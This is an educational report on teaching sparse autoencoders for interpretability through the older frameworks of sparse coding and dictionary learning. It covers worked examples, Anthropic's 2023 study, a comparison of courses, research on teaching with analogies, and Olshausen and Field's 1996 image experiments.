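# Teaching sparse autoencoders as dictionary learning and sparse coding

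## Sparse autoencoders and the older problem they resemble

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each list of numbers from inside the larger network as a weighted sum of a few directions, chosen from the many it learned in training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts, use SAEs to look for units that a person can describe. This task closely resembles a problem that neuroscientists, statisticians and signal-processing engineers had already studied for decades under the names sparse coding and dictionary learning. They wanted to find a set of elements such that each of many signals is a combination of only a few of them. One can therefore teach SAEs as a recent case of an older problem. Much of the older mathematics applies to SAEs, though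 some of it holds only under conditions that a trained SAE may not meet.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of d numbers for each token, called the activation vector x. In a layer of 512 neurons, d is 512 and each entry is the output of one neuron.

The obvious way to study such a layer, collecting the texts on which each neuron is active, fails for many neurons because they respond to several unrelated things. Knowing that one of these neurons is active therefore reveals rather little about the input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and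 Korean text. In Inception v1, an image-recognition network, one neuron responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual response is to replace the neuron with the feature as the unit of analysis. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". The hypothesis is that a feature corresponds to a direction in the d-dimensional space of activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons, and that the feature's strength corresponds to how far x extends along that direction. Word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside language models, provide some evidence for this, because adding and subtracting them can give meaningful results. In the special case where a feature's direction lies along one axis, the feature has a neuron to itself. If the network represents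 more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, the directions must overlap and a single neuron will take part in many of them.

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but their existence does not prove it, as a small example from Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a model has a single on/off neuron, and the data contain four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by its own distinct token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but must guess among three tokens when any other feature occurs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition.

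### The shared equation

Both the older problem and the SAE start from one equation:

x ≈ Dz

Here the dictionary D is a matrix with d rows and m columns. Each column is an atom, a direction in the space of signals. The code z is a vector containing the weight of each atom, and at most k of its m entries are nonzero. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the signal has dimensions (m > d).

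An example that can be worked by hand has d = 2 and m = 3. Let the atoms be a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The signal x = (1.2, 1.6) is twice a₃, so the code (0, 0, 2) rebuilds it with one non-zero entry. The code (1.2, 1.6, 0) also rebuilds it, as does (1.2 − 0.6t, 1.6 − 0.8t, t) for any number t. For any overcomplete dictionary, a signal that can be rebuilt at all has infinitely many codes. In this example, choosing the sparsest code leaves only (0, 0, 2).

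Sparsity does not always determine a single code. The signal (1.6, 0.8) equals both a₁ + a₃ and 1.6a₁ + 0.8a₂. Both codes have two non-zero entries and no error, but they use different pairs of atoms, and the signal gives no basis for choosing between them. Code identifiability is the question of whether a signal has only one sufficiently sparse code in a given dictionary. In this dictionary, the signal (1.2, 1.6) has only one code at k = 1, while (1.6, 0.8) has more than one at k = 2.

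Sparse coding means finding z when D is known, while dictionary learning means finding D and all the codes together from many signals. The search for feature directions inside a network is dictionary learning, since the network's features aren't known in advance, and Bricken and colleagues present it as mathematically the same problem. With a network, researchers also hope that the atoms will be meaningful.

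### The standard SAE

The SAE that Bricken and colleagues used has one hidden layer. In the notation above, it computes

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

and training minimises the average, over many activation vectors, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The formula for z is the encoder. It first subtracts b, a learned vector initialized at the geometric median of the data (a kind of centre), so that the code describes how an activation differs from the typical one. W has m rows, one for each hidden unit, or latent, and each row contains the weights for a sum of the entries of x − b. The vector c shifts these sums, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

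The toy dictionary shows why the shift matters. Let b be zero and let the rows of W be the atoms themselves. For x = (1.2, 1.6) the weighted sums are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so all three latents respond because the atoms overlap, although a₃ alone would reconstruct x. If every entry of c is −1.6, the ReLU leaves (0, 0, 0.4), which selects the right atom but gives it a coefficient of 0.4 instead of 2. Training can adjust W and c to reduce such errors, but the encoder still uses only one matrix multiplication and one threshold, whereas a sparse coding algorithm runs a new search for each signal. Replacing these separate searches with one trained encoder is called amortised inference, and Bricken and colleagues describe their own encoder as an approximation of this kind.

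They also let the encoder's weights differ from the decoder's, whereas older autoencoders often use the same weights for both. In their trained SAEs, latents with similar atoms had encoder weights that pointed further apart than the atoms did, which helps keep each latent from responding to its neighbour's input. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder weights and its atom.

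The decoder is linear. It sums the atoms of the active latents, each scaled by its activation, then adds b back. Apart from b, this is the shared equation, so "dictionary" is an accurate name for the decoder matrix.

The loss combines a squared error, which is lower when the reconstruction is more accurate, with an L1 penalty, which is lower when the code is smaller. The penalty is the sum of the absolute values in z multiplied by a chosen constant λ. It stands in for a count of the non-zero entries, which gradient descent cannot minimise directly. A larger λ gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction. When two codes reconstruct a signal equally well, the one with the smaller penalty has the lower loss. For the signal (1.6, 0.8), the penalty is 2.4λ for the code (1.6, 0.8, 0) and 2λ for the code (1, 0, 1), so the loss is lower with a₁ and a₃, whichever pair of features produced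 the signal.

As a side effect, the penalty shrinks the activations that remain nonzero. If x is a times a single atom, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2 rather than at z = a. Later designs such as TopK and JumpReLU control sparsity by other means. Bricken and colleagues also fix the length of each atom at 1. Without some such constraint, the penalty could be reduced without making the codes any sparser, because doubling every atom and halving every code would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged, and this could be repeated indefinitely.

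This loss has no term for what the latents mean or what the larger network does with x. Training therefore doesn't require the latents to be intelligible or to matter for the network's output, so both have to be tested separately.

### Anthropic's demonstration of 2023

Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer transformer (the architecture behind current language models), about the smallest language model with neurons they could not interpret individually. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of public text and then trained SAEs on about 8 billion activation vectors from its 512 neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 latents to 131,072, or 256 for every neuron. Most of the detailed analysis concerns one SAE with 4,096 latents.

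They had tried several classical dictionary-learning algorithms but chose the SAE for two reasons. It scales easily to billions of examples, and they worried that the classical methods might be too strong. Exact sparse recovery is computationally very hard, and a powerful solver might extract features from the activations that the network itself cannot read. An SAE's encoder resembles a layer of the network, so it should be able to extract roughly the same features the network can. The study does not test this plausibility argument, but the argument shows that the encoder's crudeness was partly deliberate.

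One of the team scored latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The 14-point rubric covered his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the tokens that the unit made more likely. He scored samples from the whole range of activation strengths, since many polysemantic neurons look interpretable if one inspects only their strongest examples. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median range of a latent's activations scored 12. The sample was small (412 such ranges, from 162 latents and neurons) and the scorer was an author, but the gap is very wide.

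Latents also scored higher than neurons in automated tests. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit, then used it to predict which tokens the unit would promote. Its predictions were right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The best single case is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, and 98% where its activation was high. No neuron resembled it; the closest responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers set the latent to zero, the model predicted Arabic text less well, and when they held latents at high values the model generated text that matched their interpretations. An SAE trained on a second transformer, identical except for its random seed and its sample of activations, contained a latent whose activity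 correlated with this one at 0.91. Across all latents the median correlation with the nearest match was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. (Bricken and colleagues call the latents themselves "features", a usage that runs together the estimate and the thing estimated.)

It is less clear how much of the layer the dictionary accounts for. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the layer's contribution to its predictions, and 94.5% with one of the largest dictionaries. They advise treating these figures with considerable caution, partly because the baseline is deleting the layer, which is so damaging that most substitutes look good by comparison. Larger dictionaries also split broad latents into narrower ones. For example, a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three and then many more. The researchers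 said they were agnostic about whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

As a control, the researchers shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in the transformer, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. The human scorer preferred the latents from the real network, but the shuffled network's latents had the higher median score on the automated test of activations. Many of them each responded to only one token, which made them easy to explain. An explainable latent is therefore not in itself evidence of something the network has learned. The interventions on the Arabic latent are better evidence because they concern the model's output, which the SAE never saw in training.

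In 2026 researchers treat the SAE as one tool among several. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They advise anyone who already knows what to look for to start with a supervised probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, and see a better case for SAEs in open-ended discovery. AI companies still use SAEs in safety work. At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) looked for the causes of a model's bad outputs among SAE latents in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs as valuable for characterising safety-relevant behaviour but unwieldy for studying whole transcripts.

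### Two questions for the teacher

With the classical framing, students can mainly examine an SAE's dictionary and encoder separately. When an SAE goes wrong, a student who distinguishes dictionary learning from sparse coding can ask whether the dictionary lacks the right atom or the encoder has failed to find it. These faults need different fixes. The framing also provides examples that students can check by hand, such as the three atoms above, and theorems about when recovery is possible.

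The framing also leads students to expect a uniqueness that nobody has shown. Students can easily remember the conclusion of those theorems, that sparse data have one true dictionary and the algorithm finds it, but forget the conditions. The expectation has some support. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that a sufficiently sparse dictionary for a set of inputs is rigid, and that under stated conditions even an SAE with too few latents will recover some of its atoms. But Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, conclude that separate training runs of ordinary SAEs are likely to give different dictionaries and different codes, and they prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary may not determine the codes uniquely. Good reconstruction also doesn't show that an SAE has found the true features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant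 Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained SAEs on artificial data with known features and obtained nearly perfect reconstructions, but at most 3.6% of the true features had a matching atom. He used the basic ReLU and L1 design on data with more simultaneously active features than many such tests have, so newer variants may do better.

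## Deciding whether to teach the classical route

Few people who teach SAEs start with classical sparse representation. Of the nine courses, books and reading groups compared below, all from 2024 to 2026, only one does. The nine are not a random sample, but they cover the main alternatives: starting with small artificial networks, starting with causal experiments on language models, or pairing machine learning with neuroscience.

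### What teachers schedule

The exception is lecture 10 of STAT 992, a spring 2026 course on the science of large language models. Zhong (2026), in *Dictionary learning and SAE*, begins with the bases that engineers use for sound and images, such as the Fourier basis of pure waves and the wavelet basis of short, localised ones. Pooling several bases gives an overcomplete dictionary. Zhong says that having few non-zero entries and nearly orthogonal atoms helps to make a signal's code unique. He finds the code with the LASSO, a regression with an L1 penalty. For a fixed dictionary, the LASSO objective is essentially the 2023 SAE loss, minimised separately for each signal. He then lets the dictionary vary too, shows the striped, edge-like atoms learned from images, and presents the encoder as a substitute for solving the LASSO, before turning to language models at the end.

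Zhong covers all of this in one lecture, and he has no slide on the limits of SAEs. Teachers who reuse his slides should correct the one that defines a feature as active when its coefficient is zero (it should be non-zero). They should also check each row of his table of matching terms, since the chatbot Gemini wrote the table's first draft.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, also treats the SAE as dictionary learning, but his chapter starts with causal experiments on language models, moves to superposition and only then introduces the dictionary. The classical theory appears as a single lemma. If a code has k non-zero entries and the atoms have coherence μ (the largest absolute cosine similarity between two of them), an L1 objective can find the right atoms when kμ is small enough. Zhao presents the lemma as an intuition, because it assumes a known dictionary and an SAE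 has to learn one. He calls the book a monograph and removed the exercises that were in an earlier teaching draft, so it suits a lecturer preparing a class better than it suits the students. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) wrote *Agentic Large Language Models* for a graduate course. They put "dictionary learning" in the title of their section on SAEs, which comes late in an optional chapter, after circuits and causal interventions.

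A more common starting point is *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained tiny networks to squeeze known features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild them. ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, has students repeat this and then train SAEs on the result. Because the students chose the features, they can check whether the SAEs recover them. In one exercise the SAEs recover all five, once the students add a step that resets latents that have stopped firing. ARENA's longer exercise set, which it recommends to most people, makes the toy models optional and focuses mostly on SAEs already trained on language models. At UChicago, a spring 2026 course on interpretability, alignment and agents covered superposition and SAEs in one session, on 8 April. Its three readings, none older than 2022, were *Toy Models of Superposition*,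 *Towards Monosemanticity* and a 2024 paper on scaling SAEs.

Other courses put causal methods first and give SAEs little or no time. Stanford mentions SAEs in the description of CS 221M, its spring 2026 interpretability course, but not in any session title. The lectures cover probes, steering, causal abstraction (a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a network) and the design of counterfactual inputs. SAEs may have come up in the seven guest lectures, whose topics are not on the schedule. Northeastern University (2026) has no SAE session in its Neural Mechanics course. One reading in the week on steering covers superposition, and students may see SAE latents that week on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing them.

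UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026), a graduate reading group, covers SAEs in week 12, with *Towards Monosemanticity* as the only reading. The two preceding weeks cover ways of testing causal claims about a network. This order has some merit, because students learn what would count as evidence before they see an appealing latent.

The public session list of PRISM's *Perspectives on Interpretability in Sciences and ML*, a Harvard reading club, doesn't include the 1996 work by Bruno Olshausen and David Field. They learned a sparse code for natural images and obtained atoms resembling the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex. One might expect the club to cover such classical papers, because its purpose is to compare neuroscience and machine learning, and it pairs speakers from each field. Its first session, in October 2025, covered *Toy Models of Superposition* with a neuroscience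 discussant.

Neuroscience departments do teach that work. In his Magdeburg lecture *Sparse Coding*, Braun (2020) presents sparseness as a property of natural stimuli and sparse coding as a hypothesis about the sensory cortex. He argues that principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the orthogonal directions of greatest variance, is unsuitable because natural stimuli are not mixtures of Gaussian causes. Zhong's slides link to this lecture, and Braun credits Andrew Ng's tutorials. Ng was teaching sparse autoencoders at Stanford more than a decade before anyone trained one on a large language model.

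### The precedent of 2011

Ng's Stanford course, CS294A, introduced students to deep-learning research. All students began by implementing a sparse autoencoder, due on 12 January, and were told that the assignment indicated the minimum pace of the course. The exercise used natural images from Olshausen, from which a correct program learned edges.

*Sparse autoencoder* (Ng, 2011) starts with a single artificial neuron and works up to backpropagation, the method for computing how each weight affects the error. Ng then sets the target output equal to the input, which in his example is a 10 × 10 pixel patch, or 100 numbers. With only 50 hidden units, the network has to compress the patch, and it often learns something close to PCA. Ng then allows more hidden units than pixels but adds a constraint that most of them be inactive most of the time. He says the network can still discover structure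 in the data under this constraint.

An SAE for a language model still has that core. It rebuilds its input through a wide hidden layer whose activations are kept sparse, and gradient descent trains it. Ng's advice to check gradients numerically also still applies, because a program with a bug can learn something that looks reasonable. He changes each parameter by about 0.0001 in both directions and compares the loss's rate of change with the computed derivative.

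Several details in these notes are outdated and can mislead a student who moves straight from them to current papers. Ng's units use the sigmoid function, whose output is strictly between 0 and 1, so no entry of the code is exactly zero. He also applies the sigmoid at the output, so the reconstruction is not a plain weighted sum of atoms, and the word "dictionary" fits less well than it does for a modern SAE.

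His sparsity penalty differs too. UFLDL's *Sparse Autoencoder Notation Summary*, from the online tutorial that grew out of this teaching, defines it through each hidden unit's average activation, which training pulls towards a chosen target. If there are 100 units and the target is 0.05, all 100 could be fully active on the same 5% of patches and almost silent on the rest. Every average would meet the target, yet each patch in that 5% would have a completely dense code. A TopK SAE prevents this by keeping only the k largest entries of each code. The L1 penalty alone does not, because for non-negative codes its average over the data also depends only on each latent's average activation. Ng's target does have one advantage over L1 in that it discourages units that never fire, which ARENA's students have to reset.

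The purpose has changed the most. Ng wanted features that would help a classifier and replace those that researchers designed by hand, though he admitted that in computer vision the basic method did not match the best hand-designed features. Researchers can judge such features by the classifier's accuracy, but those who use SAEs to explain a network have no such simple score.

### The arguments on each side

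The best reason to teach the classical theory is that it lets students predict some failures before they train anything. Suppose two features always occur together at equal strength, and their atoms are orthogonal unit vectors. A code that gives both atoms a weight of 1 has an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single unit-length atom midway between them reconstructs the same signal with a weight of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. Merging the two features therefore gives a lower loss, even if the network uses them separately. Zhao makes the general point that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always occur together in the data.

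This kind of analysis is still producing results. In the abstract of a talk that PRISM scheduled for May 2026, William Dorrell asks what any optimal dictionary must look like, without assuming that the data have true features. He reports that the L1 penalty and the nonnegativity constraint on the weights together explain why broad latents split into narrower ones and why a general latent can fail to fire where a more specific one fires instead. He also reports that latents may eventually stop splitting as SAEs get larger. An abstract is weak evidence, but students who know only the SAE's architecture could not follow the argument.

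The vocabulary also outlasts any one design. Sigmoid units gave way to ReLU with an L1 penalty, and then to TopK and JumpReLU, but "dictionary" and "code" describe all of them. K-SVD, a classical algorithm, alternates between finding codes with a fixed number of non-zero entries and updating the atoms. A TopK SAE addresses nearly the same problem by gradient descent. The terms fit less well when the task changes. For example, a transcoder takes the input of one part of a network and uses a sparse code to rebuild that part's output, so it approximates a computation rather than a single vector.

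Exercises with checkable answers, such as the three-atom dictionary, are a weaker reason to teach the classical route than they seem, because ARENA's toy models also provide checkable answers. With the classical exercises, though, a student working by hand can see exactly which condition fails.

However, the classical route takes time to teach. Zhong's lecture covers the whole path from Fourier bases to language models in one session, but only by leaving out the limits. The prerequisites also differ, and many students have only one of the two backgrounds. Zhong connects the LASSO step alone with regularised regression, compressed sensing, high-dimensional probability and convex optimisation, while UChicago expects its students to understand the transformer and to have trained and analysed language models.

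Another objection is that a student who remembers a recovery theorem without its conditions may trust an SAE's latents more than the evidence warrants. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who gave a guest lecture in CS 221M, holds a similar view. In June 2026 he described K-SVD and similar methods as conceptual cornerstones of work on SAEs, but said their details matter little to current discussion. He also thinks that real data are unlikely to meet the conditions for a unique dictionary. Potts is hardly neutral, since he helped build a benchmark on which SAEs did badly and a rival causal method. But Nelson and colleagues, who are trying to improve SAEs, share his doubt about uniqueness. If Potts is right about K-SVD, a lecturer should spend ten minutes on the idea of alternately updating codes and atoms, and leave out the matrix algebra.

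### What research on teaching suggests

Part of the classical lesson applies directly to SAEs, because an SAE's decoder and a dictionary for images use the same equation. But a teacher is drawing an analogy when they suggest that a network's activations have one true dictionary, as signals generated from known atoms do, and that training will find it.

Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory (1983), which holds that an analogy matches relations rather than surface appearances, helps show where the analogy between classical sparse coding and sparse autoencoders stops holding. An edge in a photograph looks nothing like Arabic script, but each can be one of a few elements that add up to a signal. However, later layers of the network take the activation vector as input, whereas nothing in the classical problem takes the image patch as input. Students therefore cannot learn from the classical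 half of the lesson whether the network uses a latent. *Aligning the Structural Components Across Learning Tasks of Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes and Schunn, 2011) cites Gentner's later argument that comparison is a basic tool of human thought.

Science educators have developed procedures for finding where an analogy fails. Shawn Glynn's Teaching-With-Analogies model has six steps: introduce the new concept, recall the familiar one, identify the relevant features of both, map the similarities, say where the analogy breaks down, and draw conclusions. In the FAR guide (focus, action, reflection), developed by David Treagust and colleagues, the teacher discusses with the class how the two cases are alike and unlike, then reviews whether the analogy was clear. Both procedures came mainly from studying teachers and textbooks, so they are sensible but not proven to work.

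Rand Spiro and colleagues gave the strongest warning in 1989, drawing on misconceptions among medical students. They argued that a single analogy that helps beginners can later block a more accurate understanding. For example, comparing a muscle fibre to a rowing crew can leave students thinking that its tiny moving parts all pull in unison. They recommended using several analogies, each chosen to correct another. For SAEs, the obvious pair is image coding and the toy model. Image coding prepares students for SAE research because natural images also have no known correct features to check the results against. In the toy model the correct features are known, and students can also see a network create overlap between features, which image coding does not show.

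The quantitative evidence is better for comparing cases than for any particular analogy. In their meta-analysis *Learning Through Case Comparisons*, Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn (2013) found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.56). If scores are normally distributed, the average student who compared cases did as well as a student at about the 69th percentile of the other group. Alfieri and colleagues tested 15 factors that might change the effect, and four did so reliably. Learning was greater when teachers asked students for similarities, when they stated the principle after the comparison, when the content was perceptual, and when the test came immediately.

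The finding about the principle suggests changing Zhong's order. Students could first compare an image dictionary with a set of SAE latents and say what the two have in common, and only then see x ≈ Dz. But the factors in the meta-analysis may not be causes, because they usually vary between experiments that differ in other ways too. The larger effect on immediate tests also implies a smaller one by the end of term. Asking only for similarities could strengthen the false expectation that the dictionary is unique, so Glynn's fifth step matters here even though the meta-analysis does not test it.

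Research in schools also finds that comparison helps, though estimates of the size of the benefit vary. Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin (2017), in *The Power of Comparison in Mathematics Instruction*, report classroom experiments in algebra and cite benefits of comparison for learners from babies to business-school students. One early estimate put the effect at 1.61 standard deviations, more than three times the figure of Alfieri and colleagues. *Using Similarities and Differences*, a meta-analysis of experiments from 1998 to 2008 with pupils up to grade 12, updated the early estimate and also found a positive effect. The advantage was clearest over textbook-guided teaching and smaller over other interactive methods, so some of the benefit may come from getting pupils to take part.

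None of these studies concerns SAEs, and no published experiment appears to have compared the classical route with another way of teaching them. Northeastern University invited its 2026 students to join a study of learning outcomes, but that study evaluates a whole course, which has no session on SAEs. The case for the classical route therefore rests on general evidence about comparison and on the mathematics the two subjects share.

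### Choosing by audience and hours

Even without direct evidence, it makes sense to teach a recovery theorem only if there is time to show where it stops applying. That takes about three 80-minute sessions, the class length in Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus*. The first covers sparse coding with a known dictionary, the second the SAE, and the third unstable dictionaries and causal tests. This division is an estimate, and students who already know the LASSO will need less time.

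| Audience | One session | Three sessions or more |
|---|---|---|
| Signal processing | Classical route, mostly on what changes with an SAE | Classical route with theorems, then a comparison of separately trained SAEs |
| Machine learning | Toy models, plus the difference between dictionary and encoder | Toy models, then the classical theory, then causal tests |
| Neuroscience | Image coding beside one well-tested latent | Classical route from images, with toy models as a second comparison |
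| Policy | One latent and the evidence for it | More cases and failed tests, still without theorems |

Signal-processing students are the easiest case because they need very little time for the classical half. They are also the most likely to assume that their theorems carry over, so teachers should use the time saved to cover the learned dictionary, the one-pass encoder and the absence of known true features. Machine-learning students can usually train a toy model within an hour, and they gain more from the theory after seeing an SAE miss a feature that they put in the data.

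The image work is a natural opening with neuroscientists, since many will already know it. However, they may carry its biological appeal over to language models. The resemblance between learned atoms and cells in the visual cortex is evidence about vision and does not support a latent in a language model.

People who work on policy need to judge claims that a developer has found a particular concept inside a model. The classical history may make such claims more impressive to them, but it doesn't help them test the claims. An hour is enough to show them the Arabic-script latent and what happened to the model's predictions when researchers switched it off, and to explain that a second training run may produce a different dictionary.

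## Starting with sparse coding of natural images

The classical route begins with the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Many of its cells, called simple cells, each respond to a particular pattern of light and dark, known as the cell's receptive field. These patterns are localised (covering a small part of the scene), oriented (elongated at some angle) and bandpass (matching detail of a certain size). By the 1990s physiologists had described them well, but nobody had a settled explanation of why the cortex uses them.

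One proposal was that the filters in V1 suit the scenes animals see. Horace Barlow introduced the idea of sparseness in 1972, as Graham recounts in *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning*. David Field showed in 1987 that natural scenes have regular statistics, and in 1994 he showed by simulation that filters like those in V1 respond to such scenes sparsely. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field did not choose the filters in advance. They required only that the code be accurate and sparse, and learned the atoms from the images. Earlier learning algorithms had not produced a full set of atoms with all three properties.

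A teacher can ask a class this question before showing any equations. It also helps to explain early that, as Graham points out, no code is sparse for every possible input, so a dictionary that suits photographs of forests will do badly on random noise.

### The objective and its prior

Let x be the list of pixel values in a small patch of an image. In the notation used so far, Olshausen and Field minimise

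E = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ S(zᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared error, as in the SAE loss. In the second, σ is a scaling constant and S is a function that penalizes spread-out activity. They tried |z|, log(1 + z²) and −exp(−z²), with qualitatively similar results. For example, the codes (1, 1) and (√2, 0) have the same length, but with σ = 1 and S = log(1 + z²), the penalty is 1.39 for the first and 1.10 for the second.

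With S = |z|, this is the 2023 SAE loss up to a constant. Two differences are worth pointing out to students who know that loss. First, the coefficients may be negative, so one atom can represent both an edge that is bright on the left and its reverse. Second, log(1 + z²), which Olshausen and Field used for their published atoms, is flat at zero, so it leaves many coefficients very small instead of exactly zero. "At most k non-zero entries" is therefore an idealisation of this first case.

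The objective also has a reading as a probability model, which Olshausen and Field (1996) give in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*. Suppose that nature makes a patch by drawing each coefficient independently from a prior distribution p, forming Dz, and adding Gaussian noise of variance s² to every pixel. Given the patch, the negative log probability of a code is then, apart from a constant,

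‖x − Dz‖²/(2s²) − Σᵢ log p(zᵢ)

Multiplying by 2s² turns this into E, with S(z/σ) = −log p(z) and λ = 2s², so the code that minimizes E is the most probable code under the model. Choosing S = log(1 + z²) amounts to assuming a Cauchy prior, and choosing S = |z| a two-sided exponential prior. Both distributions have a sharp or narrow peak at zero and heavy tails, so most coefficients are small and a few are large. The formula for λ also shows students why noisier data calls for a larger penalty, since more of each patch is then noise that the code should not reconstruct.

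This reading also shows that the prior assumes the coefficients are independent, which may not be true for real images. The *Nature* paper ends with the question of what the remaining dependence among the coefficients might explain.

### Two alternating steps

The algorithm holds D fixed while it finds a code for each patch, then holds the codes fixed while it improves D. For the first step, each coefficient follows

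dzᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼzⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(zᵢ/σ)

until it settles, where b = Dᵀx, C = DᵀD, and λ absorbs a constant factor. The term bᵢ measures how well atom i matches the patch. The sum subtracts whatever part of that match the current code already accounts for, and the last term pulls the coefficient towards zero.

The three-atom dictionary from the start of the report, with a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.6, 0.8), shows why the middle term matters. For x = (1.2, 1.6), b is (1.2, 1.6, 2.0), the same sums as in the one-pass encoder. When z reaches (0, 0, 2), Cz is also (1.2, 1.6, 2.0). The match of a₁ and a₂ has been entirely used up by a₃, and nothing pushes their coefficients away from zero. (With an L1 penalty, the shrinkage described earlier stops a₃ slightly below 2.)

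The second step changes the dictionary by

ΔD = η ⟨(x − Dz)zᵀ⟩

where η is a small learning rate and the brackets denote an average over patches. Each atom moves towards the part of the patch that the code failed to reconstruct, in proportion to its own coefficient. An atom whose coefficient is zero does not move at all, which will matter in the lab.

On their own, these two steps would lengthen the atoms indefinitely, for the same reason that an SAE needs a constraint on atom length. The likelihood of a dictionary is an average over every code that might have produced each patch, and under a fixed prior very long atoms would make ordinary patches improbable. That average is hard to compute, so Olshausen and Field replaced it with the value at the single best code, as Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) explain in *K-SVD*. The resulting objective penalises large codes but not large atoms.

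Olshausen and Field therefore adjusted the length of each atom during training to keep the variance of all the coefficients equal. Most later code sets every length to 1. Under the original rule, a long atom contributes a lot of variance to the images, while with unit atoms the variance of an atom's coefficient shows how much it contributes.

### A model without an encoder

The only weights this algorithm trains are those in D, and it finds every code by a new optimisation, both during training and afterwards. Students who met SAEs first tend to think the model has an encoder, because b = Dᵀx looks like one whose weights are the atoms, but b is only one term in the equation for z. In ngc-learn's *Sparse Coding and Iterative Thresholding (Olshausen & Field; 1996)*, a reproduction in Python, the optimisation takes 300 steps for each patch. Its code stores the transpose of the dictionary in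 a variable called E1, and a teacher who uses it should explain that E1 is copied from D, not learned separately.

Deleting a₃ and encoding (1.2, 1.6) again is a short exercise that shows the difference. Sparse coding solves the problem again with the remaining atoms and returns the code (1.2, 1.6), which reconstructs the input perfectly. The one-pass encoder described earlier still gives a₁ and a₂ an activation of zero, as it did before the deletion, because each latent computes its activation without reference to the others. Its reconstruction is now zero.

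Olshausen and Field drew the same distinction for cells. An atom is the pattern that a coefficient adds to the reconstruction, whereas a receptive field is the pattern that makes the coefficient respond. When they mapped the model's receptive fields with single spots of light, the fields looked very similar to the atoms but were slightly smaller, because competition makes each unit more selective. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) extends the point to overcomplete dictionaries. Because the atoms overlap, a sparse code uses only those needed to represent the image, so the response is a nonlinear function of the image. Olshausen and Field suggest that this could explain weak nonlinearities in real simple cells.

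### What the 1996 experiment found

Olshausen and Field first ran the learning rule on artificial images whose components they knew. The components were pixels that switched on independently in one set of images, gratings (regular stripes) in another, and overlapping Gabor functions (short patches of stripes that fade at the edges) in a third. Starting from random atoms, the rule recovered the components in all three cases, which are the paper's only tests of recovery.

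The natural images were ten photographs of the American northwest, each 512 × 512 pixels. Before cutting out patches, Olshausen and Field multiplied each spatial frequency f by

f · exp(−(f/200)⁴)

with f in cycles per picture. The rising factor f whitens the images, meaning that it evens out the variance across frequencies. Most of the variance in natural scenes is at low frequencies, and without whitening the squared error would mostly reward accurate reconstruction of the blurry parts. The exponential removes the highest frequencies, where the square pixel grid produces artefacts.

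They trained 192 atoms on 16 × 16 patches, updating the dictionary after every 100 patches, and reached a stable solution after about 4,000 updates. Nearly all the atoms were localised, oriented and tuned to a particular scale; the exceptions were low-frequency atoms that spread across the patch. On average, an atom covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency and was 1.3 times as long as it was wide. The receptive fields of simple cells cover about 1.5 octaves and are about twice as long as they are wide, so the atoms are stubbier. How far the resemblance between atoms and simple cells supports the model as an account of the cortex is a separate question.

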